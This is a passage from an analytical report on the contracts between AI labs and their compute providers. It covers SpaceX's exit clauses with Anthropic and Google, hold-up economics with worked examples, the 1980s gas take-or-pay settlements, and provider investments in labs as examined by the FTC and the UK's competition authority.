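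Microsoft opened a review based on its own business records, including accounts, contracts and emails. It did not read the customer's data. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the report. The company had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

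A provider can withdraw some services from an important customer and leave the rest running. This is a more realistic threat to a lab than a complete shutdown like Parler's. A cloud company that objected to one of a lab's projects might disable the machines for that project and keep the revenue from the others.

The case also shows how hard it is for a provider to detect misuse. Microsoft acted only after journalists reported what the unit was doing. A provider would have the same difficulty detecting misuse by a lab.

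The withdrawal may have had a limited effect on the Israeli unit, which reportedly moved the data out of Microsoft's system soon after the August article. Copying stored recordings to another provider is much easier than finding enough connected chips to continue a large training run. Microsoft has not published its contract with the ministry, and the case doesn't show whether Microsoft could withdraw service from OpenAI or Anthropic.

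### SpaceX's agreements with Anthropic

Anthropic accepted much weaker protection from SpaceX than OpenAI got from CoreWeave. The terms changed several times in 2026.

| Date of disclosure | Total | Monthly fee | When either side may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 20 | Nearly $45 billion | $1.25 billion through May 2029, less in the first two months | On 90 days' notice |
| June 1 | Not changed | Not changed | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
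| September, from Anthropic's confidential draft prospectus | Up to $84.5 billion | Not reported | On 90 days' notice for most of the deal |
| October 26 | Up to $120.5 billion | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |

Anthropic announced the deal on May 6 without disclosing a price or exit terms. The first terms came from SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) quoted. 龙's *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议规模曝光，最高达845亿美元较此前披露翻倍* relayed the September figure from a Reuters report. The number of Nvidia chips in the deal also grew, from over 220,000 at Colossus 1 in May to about 325,000 across Colossus 1 and the newer Colossus 2 in June, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

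The companies may reduce or cancel the $120.5 billion of spending under certain conditions (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026). The October terms also gave both sides a longer guarantee. Under the June version, either could have given notice from about August 2026 and left by early November. Cape Fear Advisors reads the newer terms as allowing notice from January under one agreement and from March under the other. The first could then end by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May.

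### What is 90 days' notice worth?

At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay about $9.3 billion during a 90-day notice period, less than 8% of the $120.5 billion ceiling. Once the initial periods are over, SpaceX can count on only that much revenue at any time, and Anthropic can count on only 90 days of computing.

The initial periods guarantee somewhat more. If Anthropic received all the capacity in December 2026 and both agreements continued until the end of May 2027, it would pay about $18.6 billion over those six months, or about 15% of the ceiling. The minimum is lower because one agreement could end in April.

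SpaceX's accounts show a similar gap between the headline value of deals and the amount firmly committed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the cloud agreements SpaceX signed in the second quarter included $14.1 billion in contracted sales. At the time, the announced or reported totals for its deals with Anthropic, Google and a smaller lab, Reflection AI, exceeded $80 billion. SpaceX probably counted only the months before its customers could cancel.

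### Could SpaceX take the machines back for misuse?

The terms that SpaceX and Anthropic have disclosed include no right to take back capacity because of misuse. But the full contracts are not public, and they may well contain an acceptable use policy and a right to suspend service, as most cloud contracts do.

SpaceX cited the exit clause as its reason for not publishing its agreements with Anthropic. In May, staff of the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it should publish them, which US rules would require if its business substantially depended on them. SpaceX's lawyers answered on June 1 that either side could leave "without adverse contractual consequences", according to Cape Fear Advisors. The lawyers added that SpaceX could use the machines for its own models or easily find other customers for them.

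Musk had described the exit clause on X a few days earlier. Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* reports that he wrote that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and called the deal a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice after that. He also said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term.

Musk described a 180-day lease followed by 90 days' notice, which would last at least 270 days. But the prospectus allowed either side to give notice after three months, so either could have left after about 180 days in total. Musk may have included the notice period in the 180 days.

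A right to cancel for any reason makes a misuse clause less important. Musk has called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". If he decided in February 2027 to stop supplying Anthropic, SpaceX could give notice under the first agreement without proving that Anthropic had done anything wrong. A misuse clause would matter only if SpaceX wanted to act during an initial period or stop Anthropic's work in less than 90 days.

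### Who would suffer more if the deal ended?

SpaceX had invested heavily in AI before it had a large tenant. SpaceX's *S-1/A#2* shows that its AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, and spent $7.7 billion on buildings and equipment. In the second quarter, the business's revenue rose to $2.56 billion, including $1.6 billion from the new cloud agreements, and its operating loss fell to $1.26 billion.

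SpaceX has since come to rely on one customer, which it identifies only as "Customer B". The Next Web, in *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*, inferred from the figures that this was Anthropic, and Bloomberg later reported that it was. Customer B accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the second quarter and 34.5%, or about $5.0 billion, in the third. Cape Fear Advisors notes that this roughly equals the $5.0 billion Anthropic spent on short-term compute that quarter, though neither company links the two figures in its filings.

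At the full rate, Anthropic would pay SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, almost as much as all of SpaceX's other customers paid it in the third quarter. SpaceX said in June that it did not substantially depend on Anthropic. Payments that large make the claim harder to accept, and it rests mostly on the assumption that someone else would quickly rent the machines.

Anthropic usually has to order compute 12 to 18 months ahead, but SpaceX can leave the deal in three. PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion, including duplicate capacity, reorganizing its systems and slower service. The deal was much smaller at the time of that estimate, so the cost would probably be higher now. The estimate also doesn't appear to include customers lost if Anthropic couldn't find enough machines.

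The supply of chips determines which company can more credibly threaten to leave. While chips are scarce, SpaceX can probably find a new tenant faster than Anthropic can find new machines. If chips became plentiful, Anthropic could move to a cheaper provider and leave SpaceX with empty data centers.

Anthropic has said it intends to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its own dedicated facilities open. Cape Fear Advisors therefore expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first. KSL reported that most of Anthropic's other large deals cannot be canceled, so SpaceX would be the easiest supplier to drop. But much of the replacement capacity is still conditional. Anthropic expects to pay for little of that conditional capacity before October 2027, and SpaceX could leave months before then.

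### Google's agreement with SpaceX

Google accepted a similar exit clause when it agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, about $30 billion in all. According to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, either company may cancel on 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so the agreement could end around the end of March 2027. Google would pay about $2.8 billion during the notice period, roughly 9% of the total.

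Google also negotiated the right to terminate if SpaceX did not provide access to the Nvidia chips by September 30, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has disclosed a similar right for Anthropic, though the unpublished contracts may contain one.

The clause appears to be SpaceX's usual practice, not a sign of distrust between Musk and Anthropic. Reflection AI's deal has the same 90-day exit after three months, according to a CNBC report cited in The Star's *AI startup Reflection signs computing power deal with SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX told investors in October that its cloud contracts typically last three years and that either party can end them on 90 days' notice.

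The same clause is less dangerous for Google than for Anthropic. If SpaceX withdrew its capacity, Google could move its most urgent work to its own machines. Anthropic would have to ask its other providers for more capacity, and Google is one of the largest of them.

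## Who can force a change in the terms?

SpaceX or Anthropic could demand a new price by threatening to give 90 days' notice. Most of the other large compute contracts rule out that threat, because neither side may leave unless the other seriously breaches the contract. But a company can still press for better terms partway through such a contract if its partner would lose more from a dispute. Economists call this hold-up, and it becomes possible once one side has spent money on something worth much less outside the deal.

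### Why a long contract leaves room for pressure

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) explains hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for one publisher, who agrees to pay $5,500 a day. That just covers the owner's costs, which are $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day to pay for it. A second publisher would pay only $3,500 a day.

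Once the press is in place, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer $4,000. The owner loses money at that price but would lose more by switching to the second publisher. The first publisher can extract at most $2,000 a day, the gap between the agreed price and the next-best offer.

The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that has nowhere else to print tomorrow's edition may pay more than $5,500 to avoid missing it. The owner can apply this pressure without threatening a shutdown, by claiming that the press keeps breaking down or costs more to maintain than expected, which is hard to disprove in court. Klein and colleagues point out that an enforceable contract doesn't remove the danger, because the delay while a court decides can cost more than giving in. They thought this helped explain why newspapers generally owned their presses, while book publishers,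 who could wait, generally did not.

Residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open, also gives the owner of an asset bargaining power, because nobody can foresee every event and writing a clause for each would be too expensive. In an example from *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Grossman and Hart, 1986), a book turns out to deserve a second print run that the contract doesn't mention, and the owner of the press decides whether to print it.

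In their model, the two sides then bargain, and the second run goes ahead if it is worth more than it costs. Ownership affects how they divide the gain, because the printer can refuse until the publisher offers enough. A publisher who expects this will invest less in the book from the start. Similarly, a lab that wants newer chips halfway through a five-year term may have to share much of the benefit with its provider, unless the contract already includes upgrades.

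### How large a concession could a lab demand?

Suppose a provider builds a data center for one lab, which agrees to pay $10 billion a year for five years. Running the site costs $2 billion a year while it is in use. The next-best customer would pay $7 billion a year, and the provider would need six months to sign that customer and adapt the site.

| What happens | Annual price | Years of payment | Provider's income after running costs |
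|---|---|---|---|
| The lab pays the agreed price | $10 billion | 5 | $40 billion |
| The lab leaves and the next-best customer moves in | $7 billion | 4.5 | $22.5 billion |
| The lab stays and gets the largest possible concession | $6.5 billion | 5 | $22.5 billion |

The provider is better off accepting any price above $6.5 billion a year than losing the lab. The lab can therefore demand a discount of up to $3.5 billion a year, or $17.5 billion over the term. Even if the provider borrowed to build the site and can't repay its lenders at the lower price, refusing would leave it with no more money than accepting.

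The table leaves out damages. If the lab can pay, the provider may prefer to refuse the discount and sue for what the contract promises. The provider has more reason to agree when the lab is short of money, because a court judgment is worth little against a customer that cannot pay it. Reputation also matters, since a lab that presses one provider for a discount may have to pay the next one in advance.

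The price the next-best customer would pay depends on the market, and in 2026 it was high. Oracle told investors on September 10 that it had renewed or resold all the AI chips whose contracts expired that quarter, at 20% above the old price, according to *甲骨文电话会*, 龙's Chinese-language account of the call. Most of the chips were at least four years old. If the next customer will pay more than the current one, a lab gains nothing by threatening to leave. But contracts from four years earlier probably covered fairly small blocks of machines, and a provider might still struggle to find a new tenant for an entire gigawatt campus.

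### When the lab cannot move quickly

Now suppose chips have become scarce and the same machines would cost $12 billion a year elsewhere. The lab still pays $10 billion a year for them and earns $22 billion a year from the work it runs on them. It would need six months to find replacements and move.

If the provider cut the lab off at the start of the term, the lab would lose $11 billion of income during the move and save $5 billion in fees. It would then pay an extra $2 billion a year for four and a half years, or $9 billion. Moving would cost it $15 billion in all, so it would do better to accept an increase of up to $3 billion a year.

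A provider that cut off a paying customer would breach the contract and might owe damages, but it has safer ways to apply the same pressure. Most labs need more machines every year, so a provider could refuse to supply them unless the lab agreed to pay more for its current ones. It could also assign its best technicians to another customer's site. Neither would necessarily breach the contract, and the lab would have trouble proving what the provider intended.

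### How US pipelines escaped their gas contracts

Take-or-pay contracts faced a severe test in the US natural gas industry in the 1980s. Most pipeline companies then bought gas from producers and resold it to local gas companies. Many signed take-or-pay contracts with producers between 1977 and 1982, when prices were high. The Department of Justice recounts this history in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989), which asked the Supreme Court to review a dispute over who should bear the cost.

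By 1982, high prices and gradual deregulation had made more gas available than buyers wanted. Demand then fell because of warm winters, a recession and cheaper oil. By the end of 1983, the pipelines' exposure under the contracts exceeded $5 billion.

The federal energy regulator then made it easier for the pipelines' customers to leave. Local gas companies had owed the pipelines minimum bills even if they bought no gas. The regulator abolished these bills in stages, and from 1985 it pressed pipelines to carry gas that customers had bought directly from producers. The D.C. Circuit (2007), a federal appeals court, described how, as a result, Sunoco later stopped buying gas from the pipeline company Transco and paid it only for transport, while Transco still owed money to the producers.

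The producers settled most of their claims. By the end of 1989, pipelines had paid about $8.6 billion to remove $16 billion of existing liability and $28 billion of future liability. The Department of Justice put the average payment at 18.6 cents per dollar of liability, though its rounded totals give a figure closer to 20 cents. The pipelines absorbed $3.4 billion of the cost and charged the rest to their customers.

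Producers accepted so little partly because they could still sell the gas that the pipelines had not taken, though for less, so they did not lose all of the other 81 cents. They also needed a way to get that gas to market. With some exceptions, the regulator let a pipeline refuse to carry a producer's gas unless the producer counted that gas against what the pipeline owed. Producers could not move their wells to another pipeline, so the rule helped pipelines use that dependence to get better terms (hold-up).

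### Where the comparison with compute fails

Unused computing time can't be sold later, unlike unsold gas, which stays in the ground. Gas contracts typically gave a pipeline about five years to collect gas it had paid for but not taken. A lab that pays for idle chips may get no computing time later in return, and the chips lose value in the meantime. A provider with an empty data center therefore has more reason than a gas producer to settle quickly.

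The pipelines also controlled the producers' route to other buyers, and they could pass much of the cost of a settlement on to customers who had few alternatives. A lab can't control whom its provider serves next, and its customers can switch to a competing model if it raises prices.

No regulator has intervened in compute contracts as the energy regulator did in gas, but most of a lab's customers are already free to leave. Anthropic has made long commitments to its suppliers and received few from its customers, which puts it in roughly the position gas pipelines were in after minimum bills ended.

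The gas settlements are better evidence of what might happen in a general slump than of what one troubled lab could demand, because the whole industry had too much gas and no producer could count on finding a better buyer.

### What has changed between OpenAI and Oracle?

In September 2025, OpenAI and Oracle announced a possible 600-megawatt addition near their campus in Abilene, Texas. They had abandoned it by March 2026, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). Some of their sites have also run late.

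Dropping the Abilene expansion was a change of plan. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* describes the expansion lease as "never-finalized" and says that the larger 4.5-gigawatt agreement remained on track. A source told Reuters that another campus would supply the expansion's 600 megawatts. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and defended the existing campus and the larger agreement, but it did not deny that the expansion had been dropped.

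OpenAI benefited from not having signed. Power at the expansion site was reportedly about a year away, and by then Nvidia would be selling a better generation of chips, Vera Rubin. If OpenAI had already committed to the older chips, it might have had to pay Oracle to change the order.

Nvidia soon took an interest in the empty space. It reportedly paid the developer, Crusoe, a $150 million deposit to hold the site and then approached Meta about leasing it. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia wanted to keep chips made by its competitor AMD from going there. A chip supplier's interests, as well as general demand, can therefore affect who the next-best customer is.

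Oracle has signed a lease as the main tenant of Project Jupiter, a planned data center in New Mexico. In September 2026 it sent the developer a force majeure notice over possible delays in securing power, according to Reuters' *Oracle triggers ‘force majeure’ on data centre project over power delays* (2026). The notice extends the period in which Oracle pays a lower, development-stage rent. The developer still gets the higher rent for the full planned term, but it starts later. The notice did not end the lease, which a source said Oracle cannot terminate under any circumstances.

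Oracle was using a right it already had, so the lease did not change. The developer may dispute whether Oracle was entitled to use that right, because the same source said Oracle was responsible for securing power. The notice concerns what Oracle owes its landlord and does not show any change in what OpenAI owes Oracle.

Abilene is behind the schedule reported in March, under which all eight buildings would be complete by mid-2026. Oracle had handed over six by the end of August. On November 20 it called the campus "nearly complete" and said it had all the money it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract, in a statement reproduced in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise* (Dina, 2026). Neither company has publicly indicated that the roughly $300 billion commitment has been reduced.

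### OpenAI's lower spending target

OpenAI has also lowered the figures it gives for total compute spending. In November 2025 Sam Altman said the company was looking at commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. The second figure covers a shorter period, so the reduction is smaller than it looks.

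Giving investors a new spending target does not release OpenAI from its contracts. Its announced deals with Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and Amazon total about $710 billion, which is more than the target. OpenAI could still honor them all and stay within the target, because the Oracle and Amazon payments run past 2030 and the Microsoft deal has no published timetable. But if most of the payments come due before then, OpenAI will have to spend more than it told investors or ask a provider for different terms.

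The target may change again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was discussing lower expectations for its 2027 capacity after candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won US elections.

Nvidia considered guaranteeing as much as $250 billion for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio, but before anyone signed, it cut its initial commitment to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The final guarantee covers a first phase of 4.25 gigawatts (Lilly, 2026, *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal*). Such a guarantee would weaken OpenAI's best argument for a discount, that it cannot pay, because the landlord could collect from Nvidia instead.

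### Did Microsoft back out of a deal with CoreWeave?

In March 2025, shortly before CoreWeave went public, the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its agreements with CoreWeave over late deliveries. CoreWeave denied that any customer had canceled a contract or walked away from a commitment. Semafor then reported that Microsoft had decided not to use an option to buy nearly $12 billion of additional capacity.

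An option gives the buyer a choice, so letting it lapse does not breach the contract. If Semafor's account is complete, CoreWeave's denial was accurate and Microsoft's obligations did not change. If the Financial Times report is correct, some signed agreements ended, perhaps because CoreWeave had missed its deadlines. The companies have not published the documents that would show which account is right.

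OpenAI took the capacity instead of Microsoft, under its first CoreWeave contract, worth up to $11.9 billion. CoreWeave had found another buyer at almost the same total price, so Microsoft could not have won much of a discount by threatening to leave.

Companies do change signed terms, usually by trading concessions, as Microsoft did when it gave up its exclusive rights over OpenAI.

### How Anthropic makes it easier to leave

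A lab can protect itself from hold-up by making it easier to switch cloud providers. Anthropic has software that assigns jobs across several families of chips, and it has already done much of the work of adapting its programs to run well on them. A lab without such software would have to adapt its programs to another company's chips before it could leave Amazon.

If such software let the lab in the earlier example move in one month instead of six, the largest price increase the lab would have reason to accept would fall from $3 billion a year to about $2.2 billion. Nearly all the remaining cost of switching would come from the higher price of machines elsewhere. The software would not create spare chips, and a lab that leaves early may still owe its old provider the minimum payment.

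Anthropic's other protection is Anthropic Direct, its program of leasing chips and housing them in dedicated facilities. Forlini reports that the rent comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, and that Anthropic expects the program to make up a growing share of its compute spending. Anthropic arranges the building, power, chips and operation separately, instead of buying them together from a hyperscaler, so it can replace one supplier without replacing them all.

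Anthropic commits to buildings before it orders chips, so chipmakers have to compete for the space. Anthropic's advantage shrinks once it has chosen a chip, because the building's power and cooling may then suit one design better than another.

Dedicated facilities create new hold-up risks. Outside partners still manage the sites, and each part of a facility is of little use without the others. A site operator could press for higher fees once the building is full of chips that Anthropic would need months to move.

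OpenAI is doing something similar. It has leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, as Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported. (This appears to be the Ohio site, which Lilly puts at 8 gigawatts.)

### What protects a provider?

Under a $6.3 billion agreement from September 2025, Nvidia must buy cloud capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, Verdict reports. The agreement runs until April 2032.

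In the example of the data center built for one lab, the next-best customer paid $7 billion a year after the site had sat empty for six months. If Nvidia had promised to take over the site immediately for $9 billion a year, the largest discount the lab could demand would fall from $3.5 billion a year to $1 billion.

Nvidia's actual guarantee gives CoreWeave less protection than that. It is worth about 28% of the $22.4 billion ceiling on OpenAI's contracts, and it covers CoreWeave's unsold capacity in general. If several customers asked for discounts at once, it would cover little of the shortfall. A slump that emptied CoreWeave's data centers would also cut Nvidia's chip sales, so Nvidia would have to pay while its own revenue was falling.

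A provider can also have the customer supply the funding. Oracle signed more than $30 billion of new AI contracts in the quarter that ended in August 2026, and said they required no additional funding from Oracle. Some customers pay in advance and others supply their own hardware, according to 龙. Oracle then has less to lose if a customer leaves, while the customer has more to lose because it has already paid Oracle or put its own chips in Oracle's building.

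### Which providers depend on one lab?

The share of a provider's backlog that comes from one lab gives a rough idea of its exposure.

| Provider | Backlog | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $664 billion, August 2026 | About 45%, if the backlog still includes the full $300 billion |
| Microsoft | $625 billion, December 2025 | About 45%, according to Microsoft |
| CoreWeave | $66.8 billion, December 2025 | At most about a third |

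The CoreWeave share assumes that OpenAI spends the maximum under all three contracts. It has probably fallen since, because CoreWeave has kept signing other customers.

Oracle and Microsoft have similar shares, but Oracle is much more exposed. Its OpenAI contract averages about $60 billion a year, two-thirds of the $90 billion in total revenue that Oracle expects for the fiscal year ending in May 2027. OpenAI owed Microsoft roughly $280 billion over several years, which is about equal to Microsoft's total revenue in fiscal 2025 alone. Microsoft could also use spare chips for its own products, as it already does when capacity is short.

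Oracle had also reportedly taken on more than $100 billion of debt to build for OpenAI, and it has leases it cannot end. It is in much the same position as the gas pipelines, which owed producers fixed sums while their customers bought less. Oracle does not expect positive free cash flow (the cash left after investment) until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year. If OpenAI asked to pay less before then, Oracle would find the lost income hard to absorb, but refusing would also be risky.

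OpenAI would also have reason to be careful. It trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. At the end of August, 97.9% of Oracle's AI chips were in use, so a lab that fell out with Oracle could not expect to find another campus of that size available.

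## How much influence comes with a provider's investment?

Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI, but mainly as a customer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also own stakes in the labs they supply, so they profit if those labs succeed. Some of them can withhold funding as well as computing capacity.

Amazon supplies Anthropic with compute, owns shares in it, has lent it money, is a customer for Claude, and develops models that compete with Claude. These roles give Amazon conflicting interests. As a shareholder, it gains when Anthropic grows, but as a competitor, it might gain when Anthropic has to wait for compute.

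### How an investment comes back as payment for compute

Suppose a cloud company pays a lab $1 billion for new shares, and the lab spends all of it renting the cloud company's machines over the next year. Providing the service costs the cloud company $600 million.

| | Cloud company | Lab |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Pays $1 billion and gets shares | Gets $1 billion, and its existing owners hold a smaller part of the company |
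| Compute | Gets $1 billion and spends $600 million | Pays $1 billion and gets a year of computing |
| End of the year | Has $600 million less cash, and owns the shares | Has the same cash as before, and whatever it built with the machines |

The cloud company has in effect paid for its shares with computing that cost it $600 million. It also reports $1 billion of revenue, though the money was originally its own. If the lab fails and the shares become worthless, the cloud company loses $600 million, not $1 billion.

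Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, called this "circular spending" in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). They obtained internal documents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. One cloud company wrote that its risk was limited because it could resell the machines it built for its partner or use them itself. At least one said publicly that separate teams handled investments and cloud contracts, but the documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked.

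In the early deals, nearly all the money could return to the investor. Amazon first invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google had invested about $2.55 billion by the time of the FTC report, and Anthropic had committed at least $3 billion to Google's cloud.

Anthropic's cloud contracts have since grown much faster than the investments. Amazon's past and promised funding comes to at most $33 billion, or 30% of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic owes it. The rest has to come from Anthropic's customers, other investors or lenders.

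Anthropic's arrangement with Broadcom involves no cash. Rijo reports that Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes (promises to pay later) as rent for chips it leases to an Anthropic subsidiary. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic left $1 billion of rent unpaid for five years, it would owe about $1.56 billion. The rate is 13% for notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period".

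### Amazon's $15 billion and its older loans

Amazon bought about $5.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in April 2026, according to Zinner. It also offered up to $15 billion more in steps of $5 billion, each of which depends on a compute-capacity milestone in the companies' commercial agreements.

Accounts differ on which company has to reach the milestones. Zinner writes that Anthropic does, while capefearadvisors, citing Amazon's quarterly report, writes that the money becomes available as Amazon delivers compute. If Anthropic has to take a certain amount of capacity, the terms reward it for using Amazon's machines instead of a competitor's. If Amazon has to deliver the capacity, a late data center could deprive Anthropic of both machines and $5 billion. The offer expires 30 months after Anthropic's stock market listing, or around May 2029.

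Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans to Anthropic. The companies had planned to convert them into shares, but that would have put Amazon over its ownership limit. When the loans fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to deduct the debt from money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements (a set-off).

For example, suppose Anthropic owes Amazon $1 billion on a loan and Amazon owes Anthropic $300 million from sales of Claude. Amazon could keep the $300 million and reduce the loan to $700 million.

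Amazon has little reason to recover its loans by keeping money it owes Anthropic while Anthropic is doing well. Cape Fear Advisors found that Amazon valued the loans at $146.2 billion at the end of September 2026 because they can still turn into shares. Anthropic valued the same loans at $130.5 billion. The right to keep the money would be worth more if Anthropic were failing, because Amazon could recover part of its loan that way while other unsecured creditors had to share whatever was left. US bankruptcy law generally preserves such rights. If Amazon used this one, Anthropic would lose income from Amazon when it was already short of cash.

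### Google's $20 billion

Google bought about $10.0 billion of Anthropic's shares under an agreement signed in March 2026. Anthropic can ask for up to $20 billion more through December 2030 but had drawn none of it by the end of June. Fortune (2026) reported in June that $30 billion of Google's money depended on milestones. The $20 billion figure is probably more reliable, since Google's parent, Alphabet, reports a commitment of that size to an unnamed private company.

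Google may defer some of this funding if Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months falls short of set targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded these targets in the past, but it has redacted the amounts. A fall in sales could therefore delay funding just when Anthropic's fixed compute bills became harder to pay.

Google's financing also depends on conditions in certain compute agreements with third parties. Depending on their wording, these conditions could affect how Anthropic deals with its other suppliers.

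Google's $20 billion in financing falls by up to $10 billion if Google uses an option to buy shares alongside Anthropic's public offering. Anthropic completed a private sale of shares on November 20, the day the public offering closed (Anthropic, 2026). If Google was the buyer, as little as $10 billion of the financing may remain.

Amazon and Google together could hold back at most $35 billion from Anthropic, about 16% of the sum of its cash and short-term investments at the end of September and the roughly $91.6 billion it then raised from the public. Anthropic could probably manage without that money for a while. Replacing the machines would be much harder, because it usually has to order them more than a year ahead.

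### What the ownership caps limit

Anthropic's agreements limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own cap. If Amazon waived its cap and converted all its loans to shares, it could own about 3.5 billion shares, judging by the values that Cape Fear Advisors reports. That would be roughly a fifth of Anthropic, based on the price and valuation in its May funding round.

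A provider that held Anthropic's non-voting shares would get a vote only where the law requires one. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes this class of shares, which is held mainly by business partners. Most of Anthropic's directors are elected by a trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic. A company owned by the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

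The caps may protect the investors as much as Anthropic. UK guidance allows the competition authority to examine stakes of 15% or more, which may explain why Google's cap is 14.99%. Non-voting shares are also subject to less disclosure. Cape Fear Advisors points out that Anthropic's largest business relationships fall outside the prospectus sections on major shareholders and related parties, because those sections cover holders of voting stock.

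A large stake also gives Amazon a reason not to harm Anthropic. Amazon valued its Anthropic shares and loans at $238.7 billion at the end of September. If a shortage of machines reduced Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would lose almost $24 billion, more than two years of Anthropic's average minimum payments to Amazon.

### How the OpenAI investments compare

Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI's for-profit company after a restructuring in October 2025. Later investments have probably reduced that share. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, so Microsoft cannot use its stake to choose the board.

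Amazon's February 2026 investment in OpenAI is similar to its deal with Anthropic. If OpenAI received the full $50 billion and spent it all with Amazon, the money would cover half of the $100 billion in cloud services that OpenAI added to its order.

| Investor and lab | Votes | Money the investor could still hold back | Compute the lab has agreed to buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | None, except where the law requires them | Up to $15 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
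| Google and Anthropic | None, except where the law requires them | Up to $20 billion, less if Google used its option | At least $121.3 billion |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Cannot choose the board | No large sum announced | $250 billion, announced in October 2025 |
| Amazon and OpenAI | Not published | Up to $35 billion when they signed, subject to conditions | $138 billion, announced |

In each case, the compute deal is several times larger than the money the investor could hold back. An investor without voting rights may therefore have more influence through its data centers than through its financing. But withholding capacity it has already promised could breach its contract, so this influence comes mostly from decisions about new machines.

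Amazon now has a financial interest in both labs, so it can profit whichever does better. That may make it less afraid of losing one as a customer.

### What the FTC staff found

The FTC ordered the five companies to provide information in January 2024 and published its staff's report a year later. Staff described the partnerships without assessing whether anyone had broken the law. They also left out many company names, so it is often unclear which partnership had which terms.

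Some terms gave cloud companies influence without votes. At least one partnership allowed the cloud company's senior executives to consult with or advise the lab, and at least one required the lab to give notice of important decisions. The cloud companies could also see information about the labs' finances, customer usage and revenue. One saw its partnership as a "bridge" to learning how to develop frontier models itself.

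Staff warned that such partnerships could make it harder for a lab to change providers. They cited evidence that OpenAI was still moving its software to Microsoft's cloud in December 2020, 17 months after the partnership began. They also warned that a cloud company might limit other labs' access to compute to favor its partner, but did not conclude that any had.

The report has had limited effect on policy. Ferguson disagreed with part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) and became the FTC's chairman three days later. In August 2025, the law firm Troutman still considered the report's significance uncertain (*Cloud and Competition Policy*).

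### How UK law defines control

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that gives one company enough influence over another, even if nobody buys a majority of the shares. In the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), officials described three levels of control:

- material influence, the ability to influence a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals;
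- de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice;
- a controlling interest, which gives full legal control.

"Policy" here means the company's strategy and its market behavior. The CMA can act when a company reaches one of these levels or moves to a higher one. The company being acquired must also have enough UK revenue, or the two companies together must have a large enough share of a market.

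An investor can gain influence from a supply contract as well as from shares. The law firm Weil observes that the AI cases gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a chance to consider contracts as a source of influence. In these cases, the CMA asks whether a lab depends on its partner so heavily that the partner can influence or control the lab's commercial policy.

The CMA began investigating Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI in December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him. Microsoft admitted to having had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. It was too late to review the 2019 change, so the CMA could intervene only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

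### Microsoft's role in Altman's return

By November 2023 Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, but it had no seat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. On November 17 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive without consulting Microsoft, which learned of the decision less than an hour before the public did.

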